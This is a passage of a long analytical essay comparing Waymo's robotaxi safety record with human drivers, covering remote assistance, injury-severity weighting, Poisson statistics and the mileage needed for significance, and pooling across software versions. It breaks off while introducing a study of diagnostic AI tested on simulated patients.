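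One person for every 43 vehicles is too few for constant supervision but enough for frequent help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If a request took 30 seconds, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or about one for every three miles driven. The actual number may be far lower. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The audit doesn't provide this figure either, because a company can have good procedures whether requests are rare or constant.

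Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction between advice and driving and calls the support staff drivers "in a practical sense". Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, argues instead that people should discuss the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. What the staff can do varies, and it matters more than the label. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph, so some of its robotaxi driving may be human driving in the ordinary sense.

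Remote advice can also cause harm. All seven companies said their systems would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The service's safety record should reflect both that error and any crashes the staff prevent.

The combined record of the cars and their staff is the relevant one for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because the service includes both. That record is misleading only as evidence about the software alone or about a future service with fewer staff.

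To account for Waymo's whole advantage, remote staff would have had to prevent about 841 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one every 323,000 miles. If the cars sent a help request every 10,000 miles, one response in 32 would have had to prevent an injury crash, which is hard to believe. If they sent one every 100 miles, the figure would be one in about 3,200, which the frequency of requests alone can't rule out.

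Without remote staff, a fivefold rise in injury crashes is still unlikely, and more blocked roads are likelier. Staff who aren't watching can't rescue a car that doesn't recognise the danger. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman gives the example of the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. It alerted the remote centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. Several companies say they often design a car to stop safely, typically at the roadside, when it recognises a problem but can't reach anyone.

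Data on interventions would show how much the staff contribute. Companies would need to publish the number of requests per mile and, for each request, the reason, the advice given, whether the car followed it and whether a crash came soon afterwards. Cars request help in difficult situations, so comparing crash rates with and without assistance wouldn't isolate the staff's effect. Independent researchers could instead replay a random sample of requests in simulation, once with the advice the car received and once with no reply. The difference in crashes would estimate what the staff add, and repeating the replays with wrong advice would test whether the cars do reject it.

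## How should minor, serious and fatal harm be combined?

Researchers who have chosen the right human drivers for a comparison still have to decide how much a bruise, a broken spine and a death should each count. A simple total counts them equally.

American police grade injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO. K means killed, A a suspected serious (or "incapacitating") injury, B a suspected minor injury, C a possible injury and O property damage only. Officers judge what they see at the roadside, and USDOT (2024), the federal transportation department, warns that an injury can turn out to be more or less severe than its grade. Each crash takes the grade of its worst injury, so a crash that kills one person and seriously injures another counts as a fatal crash.

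### Why the total follows the mildest injuries

Minor injuries are far more common than deaths, so they largely determine any simple total. In this invented example, a machine causes fewer injuries than human drivers but more deaths:

| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 300 | 60 | 80% fewer |
| Serious injuries | 20 | 5 | 75% fewer |
| Deaths | 1.2 | 3 | 150% more |
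| Total | 321.2 | 68 | 79% fewer |

Minor injuries make up 93% of the human total. If the machine killed 30 people instead of 3, its total would still be 70% lower than the human one.

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes has the same weakness. Of the roughly 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers, only about 58 would have caused a serious injury or worse. If Waymo had also had 58 of these serious crashes, as expected from human drivers, instead of about 3, its overall reduction would still have been 77%.

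A good record on minor crashes is also weak evidence about fatal ones, because the two tend to be different types of crash. Single-vehicle crashes, head-on crashes and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. Waymo's results vary widely between these types. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes, compared with about 54 expected from human drivers. It had 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, and chance could explain that difference.

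The Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Cost Estimates by Maximum Police-Reported Injury Severity Within Selected Crash Geometries* (2005) warns that crash counts mislead when a safety measure reduces some types of crash but increases others of a different severity. The agency developed its cost estimates partly to evaluate red-light cameras, which can prevent side-on crashes at junctions but make rear-end crashes more common.

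### How weights change the answer

The usual solution is to give each level of harm a weight and add up the results. With a minor injury counting as 1:

weighted harm = minor injuries + (serious weight × serious injuries) + (death weight × deaths)

| Serious weight | Death weight | Human drivers | Machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 321.2 | 68 | 79% less harm |
| 10 | 100 | 620 | 410 | 34% less harm |
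| 10 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 3,110 | 83% more harm |

The crashes are the same in every row. If a serious injury counts as 10 minor injuries, the machine does less harm than human drivers only if a death counts as fewer than about 217 minor injuries. Medical errors and harmful posts also range from trivial to deadly, so comparing AI with doctors or moderators also requires choosing how to weight the harms.

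### Where official weights come from

USDOT publishes dollar values for preventing deaths and injuries, which are used to judge whether a road project is worth its cost. In 2023 dollars, the values are $13.2 million for a death, $1,254,700 for a serious injury, $246,900 for a minor injury and $118,000 for a possible injury. A death therefore counts as much as about 10.5 serious injuries, 53 minor injuries or 112 possible injuries.

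With these values, the machine in the example does 47% less harm than human drivers if its minor injuries are all grade B, and 31% less if they are all grade C. Under the official weights, a machine that kills two and a half times as many people as human drivers would therefore count as an improvement.

The values depend on the "value of a statistical life", which the US consumer safety agency describes as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death (CPSC, 2026). If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure reflects how people value small risks, not what they would pay to save a particular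 person.

*Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal truck and bus regulator, counts each injury as a fraction of a life, based on its severity on a medical scale: 0.003 for minor, 0.047 for moderate, 0.105 for serious, 0.266 for severe and 0.593 for critical. Police reports grade injuries by letter instead, so analysts use a conversion table to estimate how likely an injury with a given letter is to fall into each medical category.

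The fractions matter more to a safety comparison than the dollar value of a life. If USDOT doubled that value, the injury values would double too, and the percentage difference between machine and human would stay the same. But changing the fractions can reverse the result. Suppose all the minor injuries in the example are minor on the medical scale. The machine then does 12% less harm than human drivers if the "serious" injuries are also serious on that scale, but 12% more if they are only moderate.

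Agencies also disagree on how to weight harms of different severity. NCDOT's *2024 Standardized Crash Cost Estimates for North Carolina* gives $12,894,000 for a fatal crash and $760,000 for a serious-injury crash, a ratio of 17 to 1. Some estimates, such as FMCSA's, include property damage and traffic delays as well as injuries, so a truck or bus crash that hurts nobody still costs about $49,000.

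Using one value for every life is also an ethical choice. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, CPSC's 2024 guidance valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but the agency withdrew it in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. In Koopman's school-crossing example, where 10,000 children die instead of about 40,000 people of all ages, the robotaxis would still have caused less weighted harm under the double value. A child's death would have to count at least four times as much as an adult's to reverse the result.

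### Pooling deaths with serious injuries

Waymo combines serious (grade A) and fatal (grade K) crashes into one category, "serious injury or worse", and doesn't weight its results by severity. It doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.

Pooling deaths with serious injuries provides many more events. In the invented example, human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles but 21.2 deaths and serious injuries combined, almost 18 times as many. Relative uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the count, so the pooled rate is about four times as precise over the same distance.

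However, adding deaths and serious injuries together gives them equal weight. The machine in the example causes 8 deaths and serious injuries combined, 62% fewer than human drivers, even though it kills more people. If each death counted as 10.5 serious injuries, as in USDOT's values, the machine would do 12% more harm than human drivers.

Waymo's pooled count is so low that such a reversal is unlikely. Even if all three of its crashes were fatal and none of the 58 expected from human drivers were, Waymo's total would still be about 46% lower with a death weighted at 10.5. That assumption is very harsh on Waymo, but with only three crashes, chance could have made its record look better than its true rate.

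Leaving deaths out would be worse than pooling them with serious injuries. If a machine had the same crashes as the human drivers in the example, but 10 of the 20 seriously injured people died, serious injuries would fall by 50% while deaths rose from 1.2 to 11.2. The pooled count would stay at 21.2, so the extra deaths would at least not look like an improvement. Waymo calls the error of leaving deaths out "exclusion bias" and gives it as a reason for including them in the category.

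Reporting deaths separately as well, even with a very wide confidence interval, would show readers how little the pooled figure can establish about them.

### Can one total be enough?

Koopman objects to combining harms into a single total, however carefully the weights are chosen. Koopman imagines a case in which affluent robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads, so tripling the risk would raise that to about 22,600. Total road deaths would still fall by 44%, from about 40,000.

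An analyst could reverse that result by counting a pedestrian's death as more than 2.2 times as bad as a passenger's. Koopman thinks any set of weights would still let benefits to one group outweigh harm to another, and prefers separate minimum standards, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

A utilitarian would reply that every death counts equally. Banning the robotaxis in this example would save about 15,000 pedestrians a year, but about 32,500 other people would die. Those people have as strong a claim to protection as the pedestrians, and someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would be more likely to survive with the robotaxis.

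Delay also causes harm. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes a 2017 study by the RAND research institute, which modelled when to allow automated cars. In the model, allowing them when they were only somewhat safer than human drivers saved more lives over thirty years than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

The utilitarian argument is strongest if the people who take robotaxis also walk, because they share the benefit and the risk. It is weaker if pedestrians bear the risk so that other people can travel more safely. It also assumes that a city must either accept the robotaxis as they are or ban them. If the company could make its cars slow down near crossings, a limit on pedestrian risk would give it a reason to do so, and the city might protect both passengers and pedestrians.

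### Has Waymo shifted risk to people outside cars?

The two views lead to different decisions only if a machine makes some group worse off, and Waymo's published results don't show this happening to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The table covers injury crashes through June 2026. Its confidence intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Reduction without the underreporting adjustment |
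|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% | 89% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% | 80% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% | 73% |
| None of these | 823 | 159 | 81% | 77% to 84% | 72% |

Pedestrians had the largest reduction, the opposite of what happens in Koopman's thought experiment. The smallest clear improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. Without the underreporting adjustment, the reduction is about 23%.

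These results can't rule out every shift in risk. Waymo reports them only for injuries of all severities combined, so a pedestrian's bruise counts the same as a death. It also doesn't break them down by age. With seven pedestrian crashes, few children can have been hurt, but the rate for children could still be higher than with human drivers.

### The Gain & Guard Rule

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, proposed a rule that combines an average with a minimum standard. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* would require two things of a company before full-scale commercial deployment:

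- **Gain:** its vehicles must have at least ten times lower rates of deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which they may operate and weighted by exposure.
- **Guard:** those rates must not be higher than human drivers' in any single authorised set of conditions, such as a type of road or weather.

The rule requires no weights, because a large reduction in minor injuries can't make up for a smaller reduction in deaths. The group also wants the standard to become stricter. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), by the group's policy counsel, sets a long-term goal of being 100 times safer than human driving.

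Waymo meets the proposed tenfold standard for crashes with a serious injury or worse, but not for injury crashes of any severity. It has 82% fewer of those, and a tenfold improvement would require 90% fewer. The IIHS study found only about a threefold difference in police-reportable crashes, and Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths. Waymo would not yet qualify under the rule's wording, although Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal, argues that it already meets the tenfold standard.

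RAND's argument about the harm caused by delay therefore applies to the rule. The proposal partly addresses this by allowing supervised pilot projects at lower standards, such as a twofold or fourfold improvement.

The Guard requirement protects people in particular driving conditions, but not necessarily particular groups of people. A fleet could reduce total deaths on every type of road while killing more children. The tenfold requirement limits this danger for large groups. If total deaths fell from 40,000 to 4,000, pedestrian deaths could not exceed their present 7,522. But a group that now accounts for less than a tenth of deaths could still have more deaths than before. The framework partly addresses this by requiring companies to show that their vehicles detect people equally well across ages, skin tones, body types and mobility devices.

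It would also let regulators intervene when vehicles repeatedly break traffic laws without hurting anyone, for example by passing stopped school buses. A severity-weighted total gives such behaviour no weight until someone is hurt.

Deaths are too rare to compare reliably in every set of conditions, so Changing Lanes suggests judging the Guard requirement on injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead. That would make the requirement easier to enforce, but it would bring back the problem of letting milder events stand in for deaths. The machine in the invented example has 80% fewer minor injuries and 75% fewer serious ones, so it could pass an injury test while killing two and a half times as many people as human drivers.

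## How much driving does a claim of superiority need?

The amount of driving needed to show that a fleet is safer than people depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how large the difference is. Deaths are so rare that a fleet no safer than people can drive a very long way without one. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

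### The Poisson model and the rule of three

The Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count when events are independent and equally likely on every mile. If the expected number of events is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = *μ*^*k* × e^(−*μ*) ÷ *k*!

A machine exactly as dangerous as the human drivers in the IIHS data would average 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The formula gives it an 11% chance of having none over that distance and a 7% chance of having five or more. Real crashes fit the model only roughly. A software fault that affects many cars at once would produce clusters of crashes, making the true uncertainty larger than the model implies.

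For zero events the formula reduces to e^(−*μ*), which is about 5% when *μ* is 3.0. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, its true event rate per mile is unlikely to be above 3 ÷ *n*, because a higher rate would produce no events less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, which gives a rate ratio of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, 2.7 times the human rate.

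The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. Most crash comparisons use two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end, so the 3 becomes 3.7. For three places, Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, but the evidence behind those figures differs greatly.

| Area | Million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Highest rate ratio compatible with the data |
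|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had at least 63% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta they had none, but that could have happened by luck even if their rate of such crashes were almost twice that of human drivers.

### What RAND calculated

The best-known mileage estimates come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute. They asked how far a fleet must drive without any failure to show that it is no worse than people, how far it must drive to measure its failure rate precisely, and how far to show that it is better than people. Their benchmarks were the 2013 national rates for human drivers, per 100 million miles.

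| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show superiority if the machine is 20% better, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

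The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). It is a minimum, because even a machine with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing the test, with at least one death over that distance.

The margin of error on a count of *x* events is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* of the count. Estimating the death rate to within 20% therefore requires observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

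The last row accounts for statistical power, the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Kalra and Paddock first calculated that 5 billion miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in deaths, but a study of that length would have only 50% power, so it would miss a real reduction of that size half the time. Reaching 80% power takes 11 billion miles.

The report is famous for concluding that it takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that self-driving cars are safer. The highest figures are for detecting very small reductions in deaths. A 5% reduction, for example, would take 215 billion miles to detect. By the report's estimate, detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has already driven further than that. The figures in the billions were calculated for deaths, so they aren't a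 reason to dismiss Waymo's results on injury crashes.

The report's time estimates are also out of date. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, or 22 million miles a year, and concluded that 11 billion miles would take about 500 years. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, almost ten times the rate of the imagined fleet. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years, and 275 million would take 16 months instead of 12.5 years.

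In a mailing-list discussion, Koopman called the RAND paper dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, disagreed. He found nothing dated in its questions or calculations, and added that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years earlier. The formulas still hold, but fleets are now much larger, and Waymo reports a reduction in injury crashes four times the 20% in RAND's main example.

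### Calculating the miles

The required distance can be worked out from the number of events expected from human drivers over the same miles, *H*. If the machine's true rate ratio is *R*, its own expected count is *RH*. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is its square root, so chance alone would rarely take a machine as dangerous as people below *H* − 1.96√*H*. That is the threshold for a two-sided 5% test. For 80% power, the machine's expected count must be 0.84 of its own standard deviations below the threshold:

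*RH* + 0.84√(*RH*) = *H* − 1.96√*H*

Solving for *H* gives

*H* = ((1.96 + 0.84√*R*) ÷ (1 − *R*))²

and dividing *H* by the human rate gives the miles.

Suppose the machine has 80% fewer fatal crashes, so *R* is 0.2. Then *H* is (2.34 ÷ 0.8)², or 8.5. At 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, human drivers would need about 0.4 billion miles to have that many. If the reduction is 20%, *R* is 0.8 and *H* is (2.71 ÷ 0.2)², or 184, and human drivers would need about 8 billion miles.

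The formula is approximate for small counts, but an exact Poisson calculation supports the lower figure. Human drivers would be involved in 8.8 fatal crashes on average over 0.4 billion miles, and the machine's result would be significant if it were involved in three or fewer. A machine with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers has a 90% chance of meeting that threshold.

The formula gives much shorter distances for more common harms. The human rates below come from the IIHS study, except the rate for serious injury or worse, which is Waymo's benchmark.

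| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | 80% reduction | 50% reduction | 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 2 million miles | 6 million | 45 million |
| Injury crash | 1.49 | 6 million | 18 million | 120 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 41 million | 120 million | 880 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 390 million | 1.2 billion | 8 billion |

Showing the same percentage reduction in an event that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles. The size of the reduction matters even more. Showing a 20% reduction takes about 22 times as many miles as showing an 80% reduction, because the difference is smaller and the larger counts vary more by chance.

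Showing non-inferiority takes less driving than showing superiority. Suppose a machine really has 20% fewer fatal crashes than people, but its maker only wants to show that it is at most 10% worse (a non-inferiority margin of 1.1). That takes about 4 billion miles instead of 8 billion.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate changes over time. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but all these figures treat the human rate as known and fixed. A fleet that takes decades to collect its evidence may beat a benchmark that no longer describes human drivers.

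The amount of human driving in the comparison, on the other hand, hardly matters once it is large. Waymo, for example, had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed over 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one. That difference would be statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles, and beyond 100 million miles, more human data would barely narrow the confidence interval. So the comparison isn't undermined by the fact that Americans drive trillions of miles a year and Waymo only hundreds of millions.

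### Three serious crashes where people would have 58

Waymo's cars had only about 3 crashes involving serious injury or worse in 271.3 million miles, against 58 expected from human drivers, but this result easily passes the test for superiority. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer such crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

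A count of 3 is informative here because the expected count is large. Waymo could have had 40 such crashes and the difference would still have been significant. A study over this distance has at least 80% power to detect a reduction of about 35% or more.

The exact percentage is much less certain, and the count may not be complete. In March, Waymo reported 92% fewer of these crashes over 170 million miles. If the benchmark was about the same then, that also works out to about 3 crashes, so the count doesn't seem to have risen while the fleet drove another 100 million miles. At its earlier rate, Waymo would be expected to have about 1.8 more crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-six chance of having none.

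Luck could therefore explain the flat count, but so could missing police reports, since Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it has the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* contains Waymo's federal report of a crash in June 2026, when a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. If the police report arrived late and graded those injuries as incapacitating, Waymo may still have to add the crash to its count.

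### Two crashes in Austin

The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers everywhere except Austin, where their rate was 3% higher. The Austin rate comes from two police-reportable crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million, compared with 3.48 for human drivers.

Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over the same distance. The exact confidence interval for Waymo's count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing both ends by 1.93 gives a rate ratio between 0.13 and 3.7, so Waymo's cars could have crashed anywhere from 87% less often than human drivers to nearly four times as often. One fewer crash would have changed the result from "3% higher" to "48% lower", and one more would have changed it to "55% higher".

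Waymo drove too few miles in Austin for any result there to show that it was safer than human drivers. A system that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no crashes over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would not have been statistically significant. Waymo would have had to drive about 3.7 million miles there, nearly seven times as far as it did, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the 68% reduction it found overall. Teoh and colleagues note the small sample, but a reader who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that the cars had a problem in Austin.

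By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city, with about 11 injury crashes compared with about 68 expected from human drivers. The interval for that reduction runs from 71% to 92%, before any change to the benchmark. This was enough driving to show a lower injury crash rate than the human benchmark, which the first two crashes were too few to show.

### Does Waymo have a higher death rate than people?

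Zipper reports that Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's cars might have a higher rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million miles, while Americans drive around 80 million miles for every death. On these figures, Waymo's rate is 26% higher.

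Waymo's side of this comparison counts crashes involving its vehicles, while the American figure counts people killed. The January 2025 crash in San Francisco shows how much this difference can matter. A speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars at a traffic light, and Shaban reports that an empty Waymo was one of six vehicles struck. One person died, so the crash adds one to the national death count but seven to a count of vehicles in fatal crashes.

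The IIHS data allow a comparison in matching units. Human drivers are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 45 million miles, so they would have been involved in 2.8 over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo was involved in two, which is 29% fewer, so correcting the units reverses the result.

Neither version shows a real difference, though. With two crashes, the interval for the corrected rate ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.6. Raifman probably wouldn't object, since Zipper reports that both Raifman and Koopman think Waymo hasn't driven enough for clear conclusions about its safety record.

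Waymo vehicles have since been in at least one more fatal crash, in Dallas on 7 August 2026. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV travelling at about 35 mph hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The robotaxi had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph. The man struck its left rear side and later died in hospital.

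Adding about five weeks of driving to the June total gives roughly 293 million miles by that date, which is slightly too low because the June total doesn't include Dallas.

| Miles | Human rate used | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | Deaths, nationwide | 1.6 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.15 to 4.6 |
| 127 million | Fatal crash involvements, IIHS | 2.8 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.09 to 2.6 |
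| 293 million | Deaths, nationwide | 3.7 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.17 to 2.4 |
| 293 million | Fatal crash involvements, IIHS | 6.5 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.10 to 1.4 |

Waymo's rate is now below the human rate even with Raifman's mismatched units, but every interval for the ratio of the two still includes 1. The best estimate of Waymo's rate is about half the human rate, and the data are also consistent with a rate 40% higher than the human one. A fourth fatal crash would raise the ratio from 0.46 to 0.62. The human rate is also approximate, because it comes from a different mix of cities and years.

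These crashes belong in Waymo's rate even though Waymo didn't cause them. The police said nobody was at fault in Dallas, and Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either of the earlier crashes. The human rate also includes blameless drivers, such as those waiting at the San Francisco traffic light, so removing blameless involvements from Waymo's rate alone would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

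How soon Waymo can settle the question depends on how much safer its cars really are. If they have 80% fewer fatal crashes than people, Waymo would need the 390 million miles in the earlier table, which it could complete by early 2027. But under the exact test, a significant result at 400 million miles requires no more than three fatal crashes, and Waymo has already had three. With one more, it would need at least about 465 million miles. Three by August isn't strong evidence against an 80% reduction, because cars that safe would have had at least three by then about one time in seven.

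If the true reduction is 50%, Waymo needs about 1.2 billion miles, or more than four years of further driving at its March pace. Zipper also reports Koopman's estimate that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. By the formula above, that distance is enough to detect a reduction of about 40%.

Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks before making comparisons, and compares an outcome only once a power calculation shows it has driven enough miles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, published human crash rates by severity, with separate rates for freeways and surface streets. Fixing the benchmark and the timing in advance is good practice because testing again after every crash makes a false result more likely.

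### One record for many versions of the software

A company can change its whole fleet's driving overnight, whereas the way a human population drives changes slowly. Waymo's totals combine all its driverless miles across software versions. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transportation-technology centre, asked in Zipper's article whether it makes sense to compare the record of versions 1.0 through 3.0 with that of human drivers. Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could suddenly make a safe car dangerous.

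Waymo says it pools miles from different software versions because splitting them reduces statistical power, and because researchers who study features such as automatic emergency braking routinely combine versions and even manufacturers. It also points out that most of the driving is recent. About 82% of the miles date from after 2024, so the earliest software has little effect on the average.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. There were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the comparison has little statistical power, and chance could explain the difference. The fleet's mix of cities also changed.

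A more serious drawback of pooling is that a large old record can hide a bad new version. Suppose an update triples Waymo's rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 2 per million miles. After two weeks the new version would have driven 8 million miles and had about 16 injury crashes, instead of the 5 expected from the old one. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Counted separately, the new version would have a rate between 1.1 and 3.2 per million, clearly worse than before.

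Restarting the count of miles with each new version causes a short delay for common harms and a long one for rare harms. If a new version has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, showing this would take about ten days for injury crashes, about ten weeks for crashes causing serious injury or worse, and nearly two years for deaths. There would probably have been another major update by then.

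Koopman's proposal is therefore practical for injury crashes, and Waymo could publish its injury-crash data by software version without losing much statistical precision. If the proposal were applied strictly to deaths, a company that keeps improving its software could never show that its cars kill fewer people.

In response to the concern about sudden deterioration, Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review before release, with both real-world driving and simulation. This testing is relevant evidence because a crash record can't reveal a fault until cars with that fault are on the road. But testing doesn't catch everything. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update could be responsible, and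 Waymo declined to address that possibility directly.

### Carrying old evidence forward

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise between pooling the data from all versions and starting again with each new one. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that describes which crash rates are plausible before the new data arrive, and updates it with the new version's record.

For Poisson counts, the usual prior is a gamma distribution, which has the same effect as earlier driving with *a* crashes in *b* miles. If the new version has *k* crashes in *n* miles, the updated distribution is equivalent to *a* + *k* crashes in *b* + *n* miles, and its average is (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *n*) crashes per mile.

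The analyst can discount the old record by giving it a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 combines the old record in full with the new one, and a weight of 0 discards the old record. At a weight of one third, Waymo's 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles count as 1 crash in 90.4 million miles.

The table applies this to a hypothetical update with 20 million miles of driving. The calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats all crash rates as equally plausible and is equivalent to one crash in zero miles. Each figure is an upper limit on the new version's rate ratio, with a 95% probability that the true ratio is lower.

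| Weight on the old record | No serious crashes since the update | Three serious crashes since the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| One third | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

If the update has a clean record, the old evidence supports a much stronger conclusion than 20 million miles could alone. If the old evidence is given a weight of 0, the limit is the same as the one from the rule of three. This supports Ladkin's remark that calculations like RAND's would give similar answers in a Bayesian framework. The method reduces the miles needed only if the earlier evidence applies to the new software.

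In the right-hand column, the new version has three serious crashes in 20 million miles, which is hardly better than the 4.3 or so expected from human drivers. Yet an analyst who gives the old record full weight would still conclude that the new version has at least 81% fewer serious crashes than people.

The weight given to the old version's record should depend on how much the system has changed, and the analyst should choose it before seeing the new crashes. A minor map update might justify a weight near 1, while a new driving model or new sensors might justify very little. Since nobody can calculate the right weight, the analyst should publish results for several. A more cautious prior also allows some probability that the update has made the old record irrelevant, so that a few early crashes can outweigh hundreds of millions of good miles driven before the update.

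## Does outscoring doctors on test cases show safer diagnosis?

Claims about driving mostly rest on crashes on real roads, but many claims about diagnosis rest on tests. Researchers collect past cases, set a reference diagnosis for each, give the cases to an AI system and to doctors, and count how often each side names the reference diagnosis. Because both sides face the same kind of case, differences in place or time can't distort the result as they can with crash rates. But the choice of cases can affect the result, and since wrong answers in a test don't harm patients, the scores don't directly measure safety.

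### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's study, announced on 22 October 2026 and published in *Science*, used 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set closer to the usual work of an emergency department. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation works.

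Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the original article doesn't mention a test, the model generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the reference diagnosis.

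Both models could make mistakes, so the researchers checked them. Doctors reviewed 508 of the simulated replies and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Doctors also re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic marker on five. In four of those five, the marker had been too strict.

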